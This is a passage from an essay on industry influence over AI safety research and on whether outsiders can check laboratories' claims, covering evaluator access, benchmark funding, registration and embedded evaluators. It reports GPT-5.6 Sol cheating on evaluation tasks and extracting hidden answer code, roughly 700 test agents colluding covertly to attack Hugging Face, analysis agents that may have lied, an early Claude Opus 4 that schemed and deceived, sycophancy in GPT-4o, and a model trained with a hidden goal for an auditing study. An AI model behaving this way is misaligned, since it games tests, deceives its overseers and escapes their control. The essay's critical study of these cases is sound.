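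Many of the industry-funded heart researchers also received government grants. The same could happen in AI, where industry-funded papers have about twice the median citations of publicly funded ones. A public agency that ranked applicants for safety grants by citations would tend to choose people companies had already funded.

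## Can outsiders check what the laboratories claim?

A biased finding does limited damage if people independent of the laboratory can test it and say publicly that it is wrong. Merton's organized skepticism depends on such people, but AI laboratories control much of what outsiders need to do this.

### What a critic needs

A critic needs access to the model and to the data behind the company's claims about it. She also needs the legal freedom to run tests and publish the results, and enough money and skill to do the work well. Even then, she may achieve little if the company faces no consequences for ignoring a sound objection.

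Journal peer review meets these conditions less fully than its reputation suggests. Referees normally read a manuscript without repeating the experiments, and they miss many errors. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and her colleagues at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, put eight errors into a paper and sent it to referees. The 221 who reviewed it found an average of two errors each. But authors must address the errors referees do find, because the editor can refuse to publish the paper.

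AI companies report many of their safety findings in system cards or in papers on their own websites.

| What a critic needs | Journal peer review | System card | Paper on a company's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Referees see the manuscript, and sometimes the code and data | Chosen testers use the model early; readers see only the report | Readers can use any code or open model that the company releases |
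| Legal freedom | Referees can recommend rejection but must keep the manuscript confidential | Testers often sign confidentiality agreements | Readers can criticize freely, but the company's terms limit tests of its models |
| Money and skill | Specialists, usually unpaid and short of time | The developer's staff and a few outside groups | Whatever the reader has |
| An audience that must respond | The editor can refuse the paper | None, unless a law or contract provides one | None, even if the company invites comments |

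Outside testers who contribute to a system card can use the model before the public can, which is much more access than most referees get to the work they review. But the developer chooses the testers, writes the card and decides when to release the model. Even testers who have studied a model closely usually can't block its release, although a referee can block a paper after hardly testing it.

### One test, three answers

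When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on the tester's judgement. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This was hard to calculate because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. It exploited faults in the tests or used methods that the tasks did not allow, and in one case it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

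METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained for several of the long tasks. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out.

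Suppose a hypothetical model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester drops the four attempts that involved cheating. The same ten attempts therefore put its 50% horizon below, above or at 20 hours, depending on how the tester treats cheating.

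No rule for scoring cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success credits the model with programming when it only found the answer. If OpenAI had been the only tester, it could have published only the figure that suited it and still described its method truthfully. The 270-hour figure would help sell the model as a programmer, and the 11.3-hour figure would help show that it was not dangerously capable. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust.

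METR still had to judge how dangerous the model was, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

METR was working under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and said it had not changed any conclusion after their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same notice, so OpenAI did not introduce these terms in response to this evaluation's results.

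METR found the model's blatant misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect such behaviour and was willing to report it. METR might worry more about a successor that seemed to behave much better, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Tests before release can't settle whether the successor behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour. METR thought that finding out would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which is one reason for proposals to embed evaluators in the companies.

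### Six days at OpenAI

METR briefly had such access after the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises trying to work out what had happened.

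The outside reviewers saw far more than an ordinary critic would. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the AI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. The reviewers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, which would be a large sum for most university groups.

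Access improved because the investigators questioned what they received. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators asked how it had built the dataset and pointed out gaps. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided another 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then expanded and revised its report as a result. Such questioning is roughly what Merton meant by organized skepticism, although it happened in private and OpenAI could have refused.

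METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow scope of seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for, about whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, or whether its planned remedies would help. The Decoder reports that METR wanted full investigations of such incidents to trace the behaviour back to training and judge the remedies, which could take weeks or months.

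The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the events under investigation. METR caught the agents doing the analysis making errors and accepting the attackers' point of view too readily, and could not rule out that they had lied.

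OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public one to thirty, with paraphrases of some others. But OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could describe the terms of the investigation, and according to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

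METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. It admitted that it wanted to stay on good terms with AI companies and avoid discouraging them from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected how it drafted and redacted the text. It stood by its main conclusions. Resource dependence theory predicts this kind of pressure, which can arise even without a threat.

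### Permission to test and freedom to talk

METR works by agreement with the laboratories. A researcher without an agreement has to accept a company's terms of service, which commonly forbid users to get around a model's safeguards. But she may have to get around the safeguards to find out whether they work, and the company can then close her account or, in principle, sue her. If the company restricts some of a model's functions to approved customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, she may not be able to test those functions.

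*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and his colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue people who tested models in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found. Companies would also protect these people from losing their accounts, with help from independent bodies that could vet researchers or review suspensions. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter in support. Longpre and his colleagues were unhappy with the companies' existing access programmes partly because each company could choose its own critics, which is how industrial selection would begin.

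A malicious user could claim to be a researcher. The proposal tries to address this by protecting only people who follow the disclosure rules, but a company may not know who someone is until they have got around its safeguards. Vetting would help, but would also make testing harder for people without a university affiliation or a well-known employer.

Companies have made some changes since then, all of them voluntary. OpenAI saw an early draft of the proposal and extended its promise to security researchers to cover some research on model safety. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI testers from the law against breaking digital locks, because it thought the testers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reporting software flaws, published a standard promise for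 AI companies to adopt. Companies that want to remain free to ban testers can decline to adopt it.

Former employees can know from their own work how a laboratory tests its models, so banning them from criticizing it is especially damaging. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which it dropped in May 2024, had also forbidden departing employees to mention that the agreements existed. Until the terms became public, outsiders could not tell whether a researcher who left quietly was satisfied or bound to silence.

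A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns publicly. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Since January 2026, a California law has protected certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but not those who talk to journalists. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain in force, so former employees who are free to call a laboratory careless may still be barred from publishing the test results that would prove it.

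### Who paid for the mathematics test

Critics who are free to speak may still need money from the companies they assess. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems for testing AI models. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch revealed that day that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

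In January a contractor who had worked on the problems complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI. More than sixty mathematicians had helped to write the problems, and according to The Decoder most believed that only Epoch would use them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Fortune, 2025).

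Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* is franker about Epoch's own part. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission, but Epoch could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Epoch also disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. OpenAI could see the questions and answers, except for the solutions to a set of fifty that Epoch was preparing for independent tests.

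A company that has the answers to a test can train a model on them, or on very similar problems, and the model's score will then overstate what it can do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But the test was supposed to let outsiders check OpenAI's claims independently, and the arrangement left them relying on the company's word.

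Although OpenAI had paid Epoch, Epoch was willing to publish an embarrassing figure about an OpenAI model. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch had tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had claimed. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI's claim was false, because OpenAI may have used a more powerful version the previous December, given it more computing power, or tested it on different problems.

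Epoch AI has also compared developers' own scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, with the results of its own runs. Most scores were close, and exaggeration seemed rare. This is good evidence of honest reporting on a test that anyone can repeat, but weaker evidence about tests that only the company can run, where exaggeration would be much harder to catch.

Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the benchmark's main page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The page also reports errors unrelated to the funding. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another twelve, 42% in total. Only twelve of the remaining problems are public. Keeping the others secret prevents models from learning the answers, but it also means most mathematicians can't check the problems for mistakes.

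Epoch AI has since avoided part of this difficulty. It announced a set of 68 problems written in Lean, which lets a computer check any proof. The problems are unsolved, so no sponsor can have the answers in advance.

Epoch AI still needs funders. Its published list shows that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that supported CHAI, gave it about $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving's main donor has invested in Anthropic, so this money is also connected to a frontier laboratory, but readers can at least look up the grant.

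### Companies as critics

Frontier laboratories have the money and skill that many outside critics lack, and some have used them to check one another. In June and July 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well overall as Anthropic's own models, or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests.

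OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were good at sticking to their instructions, but that users could get around their safeguards more easily than those of o3 or o4-mini. On OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, which kept them from making many false statements but made them less useful.

Anthropic had little commercial reason to announce that a rival's model matched its own, which makes that finding more credible. But the tests had limits. Each company used the other's models through the standard developer API, with some safety filters switched off. Anthropic could not run tests that required access to the models' private reasoning, and it used a version of Claude to grade the conversations. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. The tested models had been on sale for some time, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the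 results came out, so the exchange could not have delayed a launch.

The company whose model is being tested also decides whether to allow this kind of testing. On August 1, 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI to run safety tests and comparisons.

OpenAI has usefully criticized tests that it had recommended. In 2024 it selected 500 programming problems and published them as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that o3 had often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about a sixth of the whole set. Many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also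 reproduce parts of the published answers, a sign that the answers were in their training data.

OpenAI told other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later it withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks were broken. The best models were passing 80% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

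These audits matter for safety as well as for league tables. OpenAI uses its measurements of model ability in safety decisions, and it acknowledged that faulty tests could misrepresent how safe a model is. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the center had adopted the test for its public dashboard, partly to inform discussions of AI safety.

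A company has a reason to look for faults that lower its scores. The February audit checked only problems that o3 had trouble solving, so it was bound to find mostly errors that made models look too weak. But OpenAI also reported that models had seen the answers, and in July it looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass, both of which make models look too strong.

Outsiders had noticed some of the problems earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records. A programmer with the access and skill to check the whole set had found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, but got no reply after reporting this to the maintainers.

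### Has an outside check stopped a release?

None of these checks is known to have delayed a model's release or forced a company to withdraw a claim that a model was safe. METR agreed that GPT-5.6 Sol could not automate AI research, and its later investigation began after the harm had happened. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic covered models that people were already using.

The nearest case may be Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception. In 2025 it examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published the advice in its system card that May, said that it had since largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. However, Anthropic had not claimed that the early version was safe, and outsiders can't tell whether the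 company would have made the same fixes without Apollo.

Outside tests have led to smaller repairs. In 2025, for example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

The clearest reversal came from customers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them absurdly and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later admitted that it had released the update because its standard tests and users' ratings looked good, even though some of its own testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. Customers needed no special permission to notice the flattery, and OpenAI had to listen because they could leave. But they could notice it only after the release, and the fault was easy to see.

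Reversals may be rare because companies hold back unsafe models before anyone else sees them, repair faults privately after a tester's warning, choose lenient testers, or ignore strict ones. An outsider who sees only the final report would have trouble telling these possibilities apart, so the shortage of reversals does not show that outside checks are useless or that the companies' claims are sound.

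A better record would state what the company claimed before each test, what the testers concluded before the company reviewed their draft, and what the company then changed. If testers often objected and companies often delayed or altered their models, the checks would have some effect. If companies still released their models on schedule despite frequent objections, the testers would have access but no influence. If testers rarely objected, readers would still need to know whether the testers could find a serious fault.

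One way to test whether outsiders can check a laboratory's claims is to plant a fault in a model and see who finds it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which like most outsiders could only question the model, did not find it.

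## Can rules and pooled funding replace independence?

Anthropic could have helped the fourth team by giving it access to the model's internals. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more such access, but largely on terms the companies set. Whether anyone should trust the results depends on whether Ziman or Merton was right. Ziman thought that research on a disputed question needs people with no material stake in the answer. Merton thought that institutional control produces disinterestedness, so the right rules might secure it even when a lot of money is at stake.

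People who share Ziman's worries still see a use for rules. Evans and Packham (2003), in *Ethical Issues at the University-Industry Interface*, wrote that the values of universities are "simply not compatible" with those of industry. But they also recommended national and international codes to protect research from its sponsors, and wanted governments to back them through the bodies that fund universities. Government backing matters because a poor university that adopted a strict code alone might lose its sponsors to a less scrupulous university.

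### A research institute with two paymasters

Research on air pollution has relied on such rules for more than forty years. In 1977 an American law required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, which led to what *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) calls "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit that usually gets half its core funding from the agency and half from the motor industry.

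The sponsors agree on who sits on the institute's board and advise on its five-year research plan, but they do not choose, supervise or review the studies. The board appoints a research committee, which selects studies by competition, and a separate committee, which reviews the results. The institute publishes every result, welcome or not, and takes no position on policy. Greenbaum was the institute's president, so one would expect him to describe it this way. How the institute acted when its sponsors badly wanted different answers is a better test.

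In 1993 researchers at Harvard reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. The death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A study of about 550,000 people, using data from the American Cancer Society, found a difference of 17%. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles. Critics in industry and Congress questioned the methods, and some people demanded the data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. Harvard and the society asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

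The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study* (2000) explains that a panel appointed by the board chose a team through a competition, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team audited a sample of the records, repeated the original calculations, and then analysed the data in many other ways. Its figures were 28% for the six cities and 18% for the larger study. Some of the alternative analyses weakened the link between particles and deaths, but none eliminated it. Allowing for the general fall in pollution during the Six Cities study reduced the link substantially, and allowing for sulphur dioxide reduced it in the larger study.

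An institute that got half its money from the motor industry had therefore confirmed findings the industry had good reason to dislike. This is strong evidence for Merton's view, but it is a single case, and three of its features are hard to reproduce in AI.

The institute's sponsors were the EPA, which needed evidence that would justify regulation, and the industry, which hoped to avoid regulation. Neither would have tolerated an institute that favoured the other. A government that wants its own AI companies to win a race, or wants to use their models, is a much weaker counterweight to the industry.

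There were also many sponsors. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* page lists 24 makers of vehicles and engines, so no single company could close the institute by leaving. An AI equivalent would probably rely on five or six. Even the institute can't guarantee its balance. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), EPA grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. (The agency's contracts for energy research grew by more than its grants fell, so its total payments rose.)

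The most important difference is that Harvard and the American Cancer Society held the data and wanted someone to check it, so the institute did not have to force a company to open its records. In AI, the company that makes the safety claim usually also holds the evidence.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Other rules restrict what researchers can do with their results, without changing how the research is funded. Before publishing a medical trial, researchers register it on a public website and state its main outcome, such as deaths from heart attack.

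*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the US government. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published in 2000 or later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

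Naming the main outcome in advance matters because a trial that measures many outcomes can easily find a benefit on one of them by chance. Meta's election researchers adjusted their figures for the same problem. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on an outcome other than the main one. Without registration, researchers might have presented those trials as successes.

This suggests that public funding is not enough. The government paid for the earlier trials, and the researchers may still have picked the most flattering outcome, perhaps because a positive result helps a scientist's career whoever pays for it. Companies supplied money or drugs for 23 of the 25 later trials, but their involvement did not prevent disappointing results.

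Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the government institute had become more involved in running the trials. Their table also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, the year the registry opened, so researchers must have registered them partway through. The registry could still have stopped authors from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced how most of these trials began.

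Researchers can also ignore a registry. Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, but *Registration of published randomized trials*, a 2018 review, estimated that the share of published trials that were registered rose only from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

### Why registration would be weaker in AI

Before running a safety test, an AI company could register which model it would use, how many tries the model would get and what score would count as dangerous. This would prevent some of the tricks described earlier, such as giving a model ten tries on a test of usefulness but one on a test of danger.

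But a heart trial takes years and nobody can run it secretly beforehand, while a company can run many AI tests overnight. It could find out the result first, then register the test and repeat it in public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this objection about social media research, where companies can try a design privately before declaring it. They also note that researchers often depart from registered plans. One study in Meta's election project disclosed about three dozen changes. Registration would therefore be much more useful if an outsider could check the company's logs for earlier runs.

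Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose several stronger rules. Journals would publish company experiments on people only if an independent ethics board had approved the work, and could retract papers whose authors hid their ties to industry. These rules suit social media research better than AI safety research, because many safety tests involve no human subjects and laboratories can publish on their own websites instead of in journals.

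Bak-Coleman and colleagues' most useful proposal for AI is a law that would make companies release internal research after a fixed period, or at least disclose which experiments they had run. They acknowledge that companies might then stop investigating harms they would have to reveal. Some companies may already avoid such research. Four Meta employees alleged, in documents they gave to Congress, that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using Meta's virtual reality headsets. A disclosure law might therefore need to require companies to run some tests as well as publish the results.

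### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with standing access to a laboratory's models, records and staff, could do the checking that registration needs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late, since the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On September 29 the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force that includes a pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators.

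The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted three days later. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. This makes little sense as a protection for the public, because readers have the least reason to trust an evaluator with no record, and company approval makes the report harder to trust.

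A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. The fee can't matter much to a company as large as Accenture, but the joint business gives it a reason to want Claude to sell. An open letter from evaluators opposed significant commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs, which removes the fee but leaves those groups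 dependent on donors.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of groups but argues that their access is more limited than Altman promised. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

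Apollo's agreement is the clearest. Six of its staff will spend four months testing four claims about OpenAI's models, including one that training did not encourage the models to work secretly against their developers. This is a good use of access because a specific claim can turn out to be false. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its case.

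Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will know that something is missing, though they may not know what.

Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, and the evaluator cannot measure what they leave out.

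None of these agreements requires a company to delay a model after a bad report. Apollo warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### Auditors who need their clients

Critics of embedded evaluation say that an auditor the company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as the company's own scientists. The best evidence that they are right comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues changed the rules for a random group of factories. An outside body randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements.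 In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors regularly reported that pollution was just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new rules, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The auditors came from the same profession, so their character is unlikely to explain the false reports. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but the result is close to what Merton would have predicted.

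AI companies could copy this by paying into a shared fund, with an independent board assigning evaluators and paying them from it. This would be harder than in Gujarat for two reasons. Only a few groups can evaluate a frontier model well, so the board would have few evaluators to choose from at random. The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and Reuters reports that they have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That restriction may protect real secrets, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on one client.

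### Audits that companies can't refuse

American states have begun to require AI audits. An Illinois law requires them from 2028, still more than a year away, and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. A legal duty stops a company from cancelling an audit when it expects a bad report. But it does not make the auditor independent unless the law also limits the company's power to choose and reward the auditor.

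The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

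| | Health Effects Institute | Embedded evaluators | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Government and the motor industry | Anthropic pays Accenture; some non-profits may pay their own way | The public |
| Who picks the assessor? | A committee that sponsors don't control | The laboratory | The Commission |
| Who controls publication? | The institute, which publishes every result | The evaluator, subject to redaction and sometimes the company's approval | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
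| What follows a bad result? | Regulators can use it to set limits | Whatever the company decides | Orders, fines or withdrawal from the market |

The Commission has the best answers to three of the four questions, but it may be slow to use its powers, and it needs staff who could earn far more at the companies they would investigate. An obvious first test is whether it acts against large developers that still haven't published the training-data summaries the AI Act requires.

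### Shared funds and public computers

Pooled money can also support research that no company would pay for alone. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund until it closed in 2025, when the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, took over. Researchers who apply to the fund no longer need the approval of a single company, but an industry body now manages the money.

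Britain's Alignment Project is closer to the Health Effects Institute. The AI Security Institute started it in 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By early 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributors. The AI Security Institute runs the selection, so contributing companies can't reserve their money for researchers whose methods they like. However, the companies give voluntarily and can stop.

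These sums are tiny compared with what the companies spend. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make a similar comparison for social media. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while the US government spent $267 million over four years on grants for studying misinformation. Most of Meta's spending had nothing to do with studying harm, but a small fraction of it would exceed the government's total. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want more public funding and an international panel, like the one on climate change, to review the evidence. The United Nations agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Such a panel can weigh published studies against one another, but if companies withhold their worst results, it will summarize a biased record.

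Public computing programmes address a different shortage, that of computing power. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models and relies partly on donations from companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Britain's Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, about nine times as many as the University of Texas bought. But the smallest of the five laboratories that Epoch AI measured has the equivalent of more than a hundred Isambards.

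A safety researcher with a share of Isambard's computing time could deliberately train a fault into a large open model, as Marks's team did with one of Anthropic's, without asking any company's permission, but she would still need the developer's permission to look for the same fault inside Claude or GPT-6 Astra.
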